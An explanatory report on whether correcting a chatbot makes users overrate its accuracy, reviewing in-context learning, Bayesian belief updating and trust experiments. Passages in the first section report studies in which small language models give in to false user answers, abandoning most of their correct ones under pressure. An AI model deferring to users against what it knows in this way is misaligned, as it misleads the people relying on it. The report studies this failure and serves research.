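# Does correcting an AI model mid-conversation make users overrate it?

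## What a correction changes in a model and what a user can learn from it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These models still get facts wrong, and users who notice an error often point it out. The chatbot usually replies with an apology or thanks, then gives the right answer. A user might take this for learning and expect the model to do better on the next question about the same subject. If it does no better, the user now overrates it. Researchers have studied many parts of this process, in people and in models, but no single experiment seems to have tested all of it. The effect may well be small, absent or reversed.

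Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1859, the year digging started. The user replies that the canal opened in 1869, and the chatbot thanks the user and confirms the date. The user then asks what year Britain bought Egypt's shares in the canal company (1875). The correction shows that the user knows when the canal opened, but it is much less clear whether the chatbot is now more likely to be right about the shares.

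### Weights and context

The chatbot's answers can come from two places. One is the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions) set during training, before any conversation begins. They hold the model's prior knowledge, meaning whatever it can answer in a fresh chat without the user's help. Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory, since weights are also known as parameters. The other place is the context, all the text the model reads when it answers, including the conversation so far. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* likens the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the large body of training text.

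Each time the user sends a message, the application sends the model the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, with the new message at the end. So when the user asks about the shares, the model processes a transcript that contains the wrong year, the user's correction, the model's reply repeating 1869 and the new question. The model's weights have not changed since the conversation began.

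Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that text in the context changes the model's answers while the weights stay the same. The word "learning" has some mathematical basis. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) examines the basic building block of these models, in which an attention layer gathers information from elsewhere in the text and feeds it to a small neural network. The paper shows that running the block with the context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights in the small network. A correction therefore acts rather like a temporary edit to the model. The edited weights exist only in the equations and are never stored, so the edit ends when the correction drops out of the context.

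Riemer and Peter (2025) explain in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that a user's correction does not fix a chatbot's answer for other people, and that a new chat keeps nothing from earlier ones. They find that many users are surprised to hear this. Many applications now reduce the second limitation with saved memory, which keeps a note from one conversation and inserts it at the start of the next, so the model again reads the fact as context.

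In an ordinary chat, a correction does not change the weights of the model that is answering, but it could reach those of a later model. OpenAI may train its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026. Some researchers are also working on models whose weights change during use. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that write the context into temporary changes to the weights. The start-up Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into the weights of its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

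### Whose knowledge the repeated answer shows

When the chatbot confirms that the canal opened in 1869, it is repeating what the user told it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested how much of a model's change of answer comes from such repetition by separating the statement that an answer is wrong from the right answer itself, which a correction normally combines. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at first got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong. It corrected 65 of the 81 when the user's next message rejected its answer and supplied the right one, and 57 when the message only supplied the right answer. When the message challenged the answer without supplying another, the model corrected only 12 and changed 71 correct answers to wrong ones. It corrected none when the user just asked again.

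False answers swayed the model just as much. When the user simply stated a plausible wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers.

Tran also checked whether the model had the missing facts in its weights. On the 81 questions it had got wrong twice, the model gave no correct answers in a fresh chat, while supplying the answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. The facts therefore had to come from the user, though the model did a little more than copy them. When Tran supplied a different accepted name for the same answer, the model still corrected 77% of the errors but repeated that exact name only about half the time.

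Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested facts that the models did have. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then pressed a false answer on it over up to four messages, ending with an appeal to authority. Eight small open models gave in on between 52% and 96% of these questions. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 out of 313 but answered 267 of those 300 correctly in a fresh conversation, so its agreement with the user had almost nothing to do with what its weights held. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, since other wordings of the pressure lowered them by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points in the three models retested, and all eight models are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

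The same team tested a safeguard whose results show that a genuine correction is held in the conversation. Whenever a model reversed its answer, the safeguard reran the question twice in fresh conversations and kept the answer only if the two responses agreed. In 200 cases where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero because the fresh conversations did not contain the correction.

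So the user in the Suez example has learned very little from the chatbot's thanks. If the user had typed 1879 by mistake, the chatbot might well have confirmed that year just as politely.

### Four kinds of later question

How much the correction helps depends on what the user asks next. If the user asks again when the canal opened, the answer is already in the context. The user may instead ask about something that follows from the corrected fact, such as whether the canal opened before or after the American Civil War ended in 1865. With 1859 the answer is "before" and with 1869 it is "after", so a model that applies the correction has to change its answer. A neighbouring question, such as the one about the shares, stays on the topic, but the user has not supplied its answer or anything that implies it. Finally, the user may turn to a different topic, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

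Research on knowledge editing, which looks for ways to change single facts in a model, works with similar distinctions. In-context knowledge editing is the branch closest to a user's correction, because it leaves the weights alone and works only through the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set three standards for such an edit:

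- Reliability: the model gives the new fact when someone asks for it directly.
- Generality: the model's answers agree with the new fact when the question is a paraphrase, or when its answer depends logically on that fact.
- Specificity: on unrelated knowledge, including neighbouring facts, the model answers exactly as it did before.

The standard of specificity requires that an edit to the canal's opening date leave the answer about the shares unchanged, even if that answer is wrong. A hopeful user would expect the correction to improve other answers too.

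*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince as an example. If an editor gives Prince a new sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling has to change too, but the name of Prince's mother does not. Researchers call the further changes that an edit requires its ripple effects. The term comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), in which a simple in-context method handled ripple effects better than methods that altered the model's weights. Methods that alter weights still have trouble with them. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou (2026) found a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and the facts they entail.

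After the correction, a user can reasonably expect the model to get the opening date right, and some optimism about answers that follow from it is reasonable too. A correction is most likely to mislead users about neighbouring questions, because the topic feels settled even though the model has received no information that bears on the answers.

### Overestimation and the correction effect

Perceived accuracy is the share of questions that a user believes the model will answer correctly. Overestimation is perceived accuracy minus actual accuracy on the same questions. Suppose two groups of users look at the same set of neighbouring questions. Users who have just corrected the model predict that it will get 75% of them right, and users who have not corrected it predict 68%. The model gets 60% right in both groups. The first group therefore overestimates the model by 15 points and the second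 by 8, so the correction effect is the difference, 7 points. Without the second group, researchers would attribute all 15 points to the correction, which is more than twice its actual effect.

The result also depends on the comparison conversation, which could reasonably take at least two forms. In one, the chatbot gives 1869 at the first attempt and the user sees no error. Comparing against this group mixes the effect of seeing the model fail with the effect of correcting it, and the two may well have opposite effects on the user's opinion of it. In the other, the chatbot answers 1859 and the user knows this is wrong but carries on without saying so. (An experimenter could arrange this by showing the right year outside the chat.) Both groups have then seen the same failure, and the only difference is the correction and the chatbot's response to it. This second comparison is the better test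 of whether correcting a model makes people overrate it. The comparison with an error-free chat answers the more practical question of whether people end up thinking more or less of a model that needed correcting than of one that did not.

Belief is also distinct from reliance, which means acting on the model's answer. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured the two separately in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer correctly on the next trial, and to choose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer.

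### What one corrected error should do to an estimate

Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with the Beta-Binomial model, a standard statistical benchmark that also suits the Suez example. The model represents a user's belief about a chatbot's accuracy as two counts, written Beta(α, β), as though the user had already seen the chatbot get α questions right and β wrong. The expected accuracy is α/(α + β). Each further right answer adds 1 to α, and each wrong one adds 1 to β.

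A user who starts at Beta(8, 2) expects the chatbot to be right 80% of the time. The wrong date adds one failure, which lowers the estimate to 8/11, or about 73%. The estimate should stay there when the chatbot repeats 1869, because that date came from the user and isn't evidence of what the chatbot can do unaided. But a user could easily count the repeated date as a success.

| What the user counts | Belief | Expected accuracy |
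|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(8, 2) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| The error only | Beta(8, 3) | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |
| The error, and the repeated answer as a success | Beta(9, 3) | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| The repeated answer as a success, with the error forgotten | Beta(9, 2) | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |

A user who counts the repeated answer as a success lowers their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 75%, which is still about 2 points higher than the evidence warrants. An experiment that measured only whether ratings rose or fell after a correction would miss this overrating. The size and direction of the correction effect also depend on the comparison. A user who saw the chatbot give the right year at the first attempt would be at Beta(9, 2), or 82%. Assuming that actual accuracy is the same for all users, the correction effect is about minus 7 points relative to that user and plus 2 relative to one who left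 the error uncorrected. Forgetting the error causes more overrating, because the user ends at the same 82% as after an error-free conversation, 9 points above the benchmark.

The larger the sum α + β, the less a single answer moves the estimate. Biswas and colleagues worked out this sum for each participant by asking what they would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The user in the example would reply 82% and 73%. For someone with ten times as much experience, at Beta(80, 20), counting the repeated answer as a success would raise the estimate by only about 0.2 points. An experiment with a single correction could therefore find no effect simply because its participants already had firm opinions about chatbots. People also tend to adjust their estimates less than the benchmark does, and in the Biswas experiment they moved about half as far.

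However, small miscounts add up to an inflated estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose its true accuracy is 60% and the user corrects every error. If the user counts the chatbot's repetition of each correction as a success, the estimate approaches 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71%. If the user also forgets the errors, the estimate approaches 100%.

Whether the repeated answer deserves any weight depends on how selectively the chatbot accepts corrections. Its agreement is evidence that it understands the topic only if models that understand a topic accept right corrections more often than models that don't. If a chatbot accepts almost any correction, the user learns nothing from its agreement, and the results from Tran and from Dutta and colleagues suggest that small models come close to this. If a chatbot regularly rejected false corrections, its agreement would deserve some weight.

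A higher estimate can also be justified because the correction improves the model's accuracy. This is clearest for questions whose answers follow from the corrected fact, but it can also happen with related questions. The chatbot in the example may have confused the start of digging with the canal's opening. If the user points this out and then asks about the Panama Canal, the chatbot may avoid the same mistake, which would make it more accurate on such questions for as long as the explanation stays in the context. The correction effect therefore compares overestimation, not just predictions. Suppose again that users predict 75% after a correction and 68% without one, but that the correction raises actual accuracy from 60% to 67%. Both groups overestimate by 8 points, so the correction effect is zero. If the extra text instead lowered accuracy to 55%, the same predictions would give a correction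 effect of 12 points.

One prediction is that users will see the chatbot take in the right answer, regard this as learning and raise their estimate of its ability. The rival prediction is that they will remember the error and lower their estimate.

Older research on trust in machines gives some support to the prediction that estimates fall. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used the same Beta model but gave each person separate weights for successes and failures. They fitted it to data from 39 people who worked with simulated drones that detected threats with 70% to 90% reliability, and who reported their trust after every trial. For most of them, a failure weighed more than a success. If the Suez user gave failures double weight, the wrong date would lower the estimate to 8/12, or 67%, and counting the repeated answer as a success would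 raise it only to 69%. But participants did not all follow one pattern, and Guo and Yang distinguished Bayesian decision makers, "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The participants also had no way to correct a drone and watch it accept the correction, so the study did not test whether doing so would have reduced the loss of trust.

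## Experiments in which people correct a system's errors

The people in Guo and Yang's drone data could watch a machine fail but could not correct it. A few experiments have let people correct the system, which was mostly a classifier, a program that sorts images or texts into categories. The clearest result so far is evidence against the idea that correcting a system makes people overrate it.

### Correcting a face detector

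In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers 90 images in three rounds of 30. The researchers had marked human faces with boxes by hand, which let them decide when errors would appear, but the workers believed an AI system had placed the boxes. Eighteen of the 90 images contained errors, such as a face without a box or a box around an object that was not a face.

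About half of the participants corrected these errors by deleting false boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them that the system would update itself from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time for the supposed update. The other participants only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed that their responses would go to the researchers at the end. Both groups therefore had to notice the errors, but only the first corrected them. This is close to the stricter comparison for the Suez example, in which two users see the same wrong date and only one corrects it.

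The researchers also varied how the system's accuracy changed over time. Regardless of what participants did, it rose from 70% to 90% for some, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest. They expected people who corrected the system to trust it more if it then improved and less if it didn't. Earlier studies of human teams had similarly found that people trusted leaders who considered their input and lost trust in those who ignored it.

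After each round, participants estimated how accurate the system had been. The researchers subtracted the true figure from each estimate to measure overestimation. Overestimation was lower among people who had corrected the system than among those who had only judged it (F = 6.99, p < 0.01). F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if correcting had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The effect was small, since correcting accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in overestimation. People who had corrected the system also trusted it less (F = 7.61, p < 0.01), as measured by their agreement with three statements such as "The system performs reliably".

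In this experiment, correcting the system lowered participants' trust in it, and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the system got better or worse. Participants did notice the trend. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the change more favourably, and they agreed more strongly than those who saw constant accuracy that the system was using their corrections properly.

Only the people in the correcting group expected an update, so they differed from the others in what they believed as well as what they did. Their lower estimates could have come from the work of correcting or from disappointment with a system that was supposed to be learning.

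### Correcting without the promise of an update

Six years later, the same team separated the effect of correcting a system from the effect of expecting it to update. In the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) used the face detector again, with accuracy fixed at 80% in every round. They divided 107 people into four groups. Two groups corrected the detector's boxes and two only judged them. Within each pair, the researchers told one group that the system would update and the other that participants' responses would go to researchers afterwards as a quality check. They reused data from 2020 for two of the four groups, so the experiment is only partly a new test.

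Telling people about an update made no detectable difference to their estimates (p = 0.676). This counts against the idea that people rate a system more highly simply because they think it is learning from them. However, the people who heard about the update did not hold that belief very strongly. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, they gave an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral. They had also seen no improvement that would have supported the belief.

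The effect of correcting was less clear than in 2020. People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, but the researchers report p = 0.050 and treat the difference as not significant. Their F value of 3.71 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. Trust did not differ significantly either. The only significant difference was on a final question about how the system had changed over the three rounds, where people who had corrected it saw a more negative change. That result (F = 3.95) has a p-value just below 0.05 and is hardly stronger than the one for perceived accuracy, so it should matter little that only one of them is significant.

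The pattern is also the reverse of the earlier one. In 2020, correcting affected perceived accuracy and trust but not the rating of change.

In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues write that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". That describes the 2020 experiment. In the 2026 version, neither effect reached significance, and the system's accuracy never changed, so participants had no improvement to respond to. The two experiments provide one confirmation of the negative effect and a weaker result in the same direction that uses some of the same data, though a reader who saw only the abstract would count two confirmations. The weaker result may be partly due to the smaller sample, because 107 people give a poorer chance than 153 of detecting a small effect.

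Estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third in all four groups, even among people who had corrected nothing. The system was right 80% of the time throughout.

### Rising estimates in the text experiments

The other two experiments used a different task. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that counted most towards each decision. The researchers deliberately made it flawed by training it only on the first 70% of each book and making it treat three words, including "hardware", as signs of history. It was again right 80% of the time, in three rounds of 15 passages.

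Experiment 2 split 144 online workers into three groups. One group reviewed the output without giving the system any feedback. Another corrected the topic and rated how relevant the five words were. The third did the same and also picked a better list of words. The researchers told the two feedback groups that the system would update between rounds, and told the first group that its responses were for quality control. The topic of a passage has a right answer, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best reveal it. The researchers wanted to know whether this more subjective feedback would remove the negative effect.

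Estimates of accuracy rose in each round (p < 0.001), but they rose in all three groups. The amount of feedback made no significant difference (p = 0.389), and the groups' estimates did not diverge over time.

All participants in Experiment 2 saw the passages in the same order, so their estimates might have risen because the later passages made the classifier look better. Experiment 3 rotated the order and used 94 students. Estimates still rose between the first and third rounds, but the round accounted for only 4.5% of the variation, compared with 16.6% in Experiment 2. The fixed order may therefore have caused much of the rise in Experiment 2, although the switch from online workers to students could also have contributed to the difference. Feedback again made no significant difference (p = 0.422).

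The table compares people who corrected the system or gave it feedback with people who did neither or only marked its output as right or wrong.

| Experiment | People | Perceived accuracy | Trust | Rated change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, faces | 153 | Lower (p < 0.01) | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| 2026, Experiment 1, faces | 107 | No significant difference (p = 0.050) | No significant difference | More negative (p < 0.05) |
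| 2026, Experiment 2, text | 144 | No significant difference (p = 0.389) | No significant difference (p = 0.431) | Not reported |
| 2026, Experiment 3, text | 94 | No significant difference (p = 0.422) | No significant difference (p = 0.226) | Not reported |

Without the group that gave no feedback, a researcher could easily have mistaken growing overestimation in the text experiments for an effect of correcting the classifier. True accuracy stayed at 80%, so any increase in people's estimates increased their overestimation by the same amount. For example, if people who corrected the classifier raised their estimate from 72% to 84%, their overestimation would have gone from minus 8 points to plus 4. But if the estimates of people who gave no feedback rose in the same way, the correction effect would be zero in every round.

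The experiments cannot rule out a small effect. Experiment 2 had around 48 people per group and Experiment 3 around 31, so a difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

### Memorable errors and the sense of shaping a system

Honeycutt and colleagues suggested in 2020 that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Someone who agrees with the system moves on quickly, while someone who disagrees has to delete a box and draw another. When people later estimated the system's accuracy, they would recall its errors more easily than its successes and so overestimate how often it was wrong. The researchers also suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have found the corrections a nuisance and rated the system lower as a result.

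In the 2026 paper, the team added an explanation for the text results, suggesting that choosing better words may feel to users more like teaching the system to think as they do, whereas fixing a misplaced box means cleaning up after a faulty machine. This would fit earlier work on systems that people can adjust to their own taste. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a tool for recommending academic papers, whose users found the same recommendations more relevant when they could change its settings.

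Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. None of the experiments measured what people remembered. Researchers could simply ask participants afterwards how many errors they saw, or show them the images again and ask which ones the system got wrong. If the memory explanation is right, people who corrected the errors should remember more of them, and those who remember the most should give the lowest estimates.

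The role of subjectivity is also uncertain, because no single experiment varied it. The face and text tasks differed in many other ways, including the number of items and the list of influential words, which gave people some idea of how the classifier reasoned. The researchers acknowledge that this list may have contributed to the results.

In the text experiments, the middle group corrected the topic of each passage, which is as objective as the location of a face. If correcting objective errors lowers people's estimates, this group should have given lower estimates than the group that gave no feedback, but the researchers found no such difference. Effort may matter more than objectivity, since choosing the other of two topics is much less work than redrawing a box. If so, it is hard to say which participants a chatbot user most resembles, because the Suez correction is objective but takes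 only a few words to type.

The team also cites *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that correcting a system makes people distrust it. In the study, 605 people "trained" a classifier to recognise a dog breed by checking its labels on 25 images. They then watched a progress bar for about ten seconds while it supposedly updated, and checked its labels on 25 new images. The classifier was a simulation and learned nothing. Participants who had trained it only on low-confidence images, where more of its labels were wrong, changed 22% of its labels on the new images, compared with 11% for those who had trained it only on high-confidence images.

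Every participant in that study took part in the training, so it cannot show how correcting a system affects trust. But bad impressions formed during training carried over to new images, even after a supposed update that gave participants every reason to think the classifier had improved. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for hard questions, and so corrects it often, might become similarly wary of its other answers.

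### Predicting how the system will label the next item

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people about a system's specific future answers, which is different from asking how accurate it has been. Their results are more favourable to the idea that correcting a system raises people's expectations of it. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people, on a classifier that sorted emails into hockey and baseball.

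In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from only 16 emails and labeled about 76% of emails correctly. Participants reviewed 20 of its decisions, five of which were wrong. A third of the participants gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named the three words that should determine the label. The researchers told the last two groups that the model would incorporate their feedback once they had finished. All participants then predicted how the model would label four emails, two repeated from the first 20 and two new but similar to earlier ones.

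Of the people who had given feedback, 82% expected the model to correctly classify an email it had previously misclassified, compared with 53% of those who had given none. Predictions for an email similar to a misclassified one followed the same pattern.

But this was not necessarily overestimation. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later fed the participants' responses into the classifier, corrected labels raised its average accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and the suggested words raised it to 86.2%. A classifier trained on 16 examples gains a great deal from 20 more, so the participants were right to expect some progress. The same expectation would be wrong for a chatbot whose weights don't change. The comparison also can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of being promised that the model would use it, because only the people who gave feedback were promised this.

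The group that named words expected more improvement than people who gave no feedback, but agreed less strongly that the model could tell hockey from baseball (p = 0.010 for the overall effect of feedback). Both kinds of feedback increased trust. Whether naming words appeared to improve or worsen people's opinion of the model therefore depended on whether they were asked about trust or about its present accuracy. In the second experiment, with a model that was right about 94% of the time, feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, but people who named words still expected more improvement.

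Even the 53% is striking, since these people had given the model nothing to learn from. Of the 60 participants who gave no feedback, 17 said the model would learn from its own mistakes. One wrote that it would "learn from it, and apply it in future trials". A general belief that AI gets better with use could also help explain why estimates rose in the textbook experiments among people who gave no feedback. If many users already hold this belief, correcting the model may do little to strengthen it.

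### Using an algorithm and believing that it is accurate

Some of the best-known evidence that people view algorithms more favourably when they have control over them comes from forecasting research. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

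In one study, 288 people predicted how high school students had scored on a mathematics test, earning more for better predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, and they knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

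A second study, on airline passenger numbers in US states, gave similar results. A third tightened the limit on adjustments and found that even a very small amount of control made people more likely to choose the model. Of the people who could change nothing, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust by up to 2.

These figures measure reliance on the model, not belief in its accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the model's average error and rate their confidence in it. They report in a footnote that the groups showed no interesting differences on these questions in the first three studies. People became far more willing to use the model, but as far as the researchers could tell, they didn't think it was any more accurate. They may have wanted the chance to step in when a particular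 forecast looked wrong.

The fourth study did find a change in belief. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how large their errors were and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model were more confident in its forecasts than in their own, while those who had used it unchanged were more confident in their own. For the second round, 30% of the people who had adjusted the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. Only the people who could not adjust it became significantly less satisfied and less confident when they saw the errors.

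This is the strongest sign in these experiments that helping to produce a system's output can raise people's opinion of the system. But adjusting a forecast here differed from correcting an error, because the participants did not know the right answer when they made a change, and the model did not receive their changes. Their higher opinion was also not overrating, since they had good reason to gain confidence in the model relative to themselves. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2.

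### Language models and conversation

Two more recent studies use generative AI, but neither has people correct a factual answer. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people assess plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o produced some of the plans, and half of those were wrong. In one condition, participants chose one of two steps in the plan and the model rewrote everything from there. Their average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Without rewriting, average trust in the same kind of planner fell from 3.97 to 3.85. People were slightly worse at telling good plans from bad after a rewrite, judging 1.38 out of 2 correctly compared with 1.52 without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a revised plan must be better.

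That would be overtrust similar to the kind this report asks about, but neither the difference in trust nor the difference in judgement was statistically significant. The comparison was also uneven. Without rewriting, participants learned whether the plan was right before they rated their trust again, so half the time they had just found out it was wrong. After a rewrite, they saw only the new plan. They also told the model only where to start again, not what was wrong.

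Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied errors without correction. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors clearly reduced reliance, but not by much. A version of this experiment in which half of the participants could correct the failed diagrams would show whether correcting makes that reduction smaller or larger.

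The classifier experiments also lack the chatbot's reply to a correction, which seems to be the part of a chat most likely to mislead users. When a participant redrew a box, the face detector gave no reply, and the next round began after a 45-second wait. A chatbot immediately thanks the user and repeats the right answer, which the user may then count as a success. Participants in the classifier experiments had errors to remember but saw no repeated answers that they could mistake for successes, so the negative effect found in 2020 could shrink or reverse in conversation.

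Participants in the face experiments also had to deal with every error, 18 in all, whereas a chatbot user can ignore a mistake or correct just one. Honeycutt and colleagues noted that optional feedback might affect trust differently. People who choose to correct a system may already think it worth the trouble, which would make them look more trusting than others even if correcting it had no effect on their trust.

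Finally, a face detector does one job, so people can judge it by the photographs they have already checked, and they can see whether the next box is right. A user who has corrected the opening date of the Suez Canal has checked one fact and now asks for another, the year of the share purchase, which they don't know. Participants in the face experiments estimated only how accurate the system had been on images they had just reviewed.

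## Experiments on how people judge unseen questions from answers they have checked

The Suez user doesn't know when Britain bought the shares, so their belief in the chatbot's answer must rest on something else. Several experiments show how people use the answers they can check to judge the ones they can't. Participants couldn't correct the system in any of these experiments, so applying the results to corrections is partly guesswork.

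### Judging an answer by reading it

People might be able to tell a good answer from a bad one by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 301 people saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini trivia questions.

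When the models explained their answers in their usual way, participants could hardly tell the right ones from the wrong ones. They were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time.

Participants also overestimated how accurate GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were on the exam questions. The overestimation may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the set right and PaLM 2 only 50%, so even someone who knew roughly how accurate the models usually are would have overrated them here.

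In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate.

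People therefore already overestimate chatbots to some extent before anyone corrects anything. The result on length also suggests that if a chatbot explains itself at greater length after a correction, users may believe its next answer more for that reason alone. Since people learn so little from reading an answer they can't check, they probably rely heavily on the chatbot's record on other questions.

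### From familiar items to unfamiliar ones

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied how people use that record. They showed 300 people a series of images, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether each label was accurate. Half of the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Familiar items, such as a circle or a horse, alternated with unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar animals were real but obscure, such as the markhor. The researchers invented the unfamiliar shapes and gave them names like "Scleratice".

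Participants were never told whether the AI's labels were right. They could judge the familiar items themselves, and did so correctly 99.7% of the time for shapes and 90.4% for animals. On the unfamiliar items they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Their agreement with the AI on those items therefore showed how much they trusted it, with almost no influence from their own knowledge.

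The AI's accuracy was 80% in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. People were more likely to accept the label on an unfamiliar item if the AI had been right about the familiar item just before it. The odds ratio was 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals. If someone accepted half of the unfamiliar labels after a wrong familiar one, a ratio of 1.62 means they would accept about 62% after a right one. (The regression coefficient reported for animals, 0.576, corresponds to a ratio of about 1.78, so one of the two animal figures may be a slip.)

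The odds ratios probably combine a reaction to the latest answer with a general loss of trust during the middle ten trials. Most of the AI's errors fell in those trials, so a person who had just seen a wrong label had usually seen several, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The Suez user is in a similar position, where the opening date is the familiar item and the share purchase is the unfamiliar one. The chatbot has just got the familiar item wrong, so the user should be less willing to believe the year it gives for the shares. The correction effect would then be negative relative to someone whose chatbot got the date right at once. Relative to someone who saw the same error and said nothing, the effect depends on how the user interprets the chatbot's repeating the corrected date. If they treat it as a new success on a familiar item, they may become more willing to believe the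 next answer, perhaps by as much as the odds ratios indicate.

Using an AI's accuracy on familiar items to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones works well if the AI is about equally accurate on both. Pareek and colleagues warn that otherwise people trust the AI too much or too little.

### A message announcing an update

Accuracy returned to 80% for the last ten trials. Before those trials, four fifths of the participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its underlying model had been updated. The other fifth saw no message.

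Trust fell in the bad phase, from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Better accuracy restored only part of the lost trust in the group that saw no message, while trust ended above its starting level in the group that was told about an update.

Accuracy recovered at the same time as the message appeared, so the whole rise in trust can't be attributed to the message. But everyone saw the same recovery, and in both tasks people who were told about the update still ended about 0.7 points higher than people who saw no message. Accuracy had only returned to its original 80%, so participants had seen nothing to justify trusting the AI more than at the start. This looks like the overrating that a correction might produce, because people trusted the system more than its record warranted after hearing that it had improved. However, trust was measured with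 a questionnaire, and participants did not estimate the AI's accuracy. The statistical tests also compare the messages with one another, not with the starting level of trust.

The promise of an update made no detectable difference in the face-detector experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, where accuracy never changed. Here the announcement followed a run of obvious failures and accuracy then rose sharply, which may have made the announcement easier to believe. One participant wrote that the update helped because "The AI also seemed to do better".

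A chatbot usually replies to a correction by thanking the user and admitting the error, which is closer to the apology than to this kind of announcement. The apology restored significantly more trust than the denial, but Pareek and colleagues report no significant advantage for it over no message. The promise did about as well as no message. Some participants dismissed it as insincere, although one trusted the AI more because "it seemed like it was learning". A notice that the chatbot has updated its saved memory might be closer to the message that worked best, especially if users don't know that the model's weights stay the same.

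### Which questions people connect

The Pareek experiment used items of one type, either shapes or animals. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and people may not see one answer as relevant to the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe how people generalize from one question to another with a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). It gives a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, when the person has seen it answer question x′ but not x. In the Suez example, x′ is the opening date and x is the share purchase.

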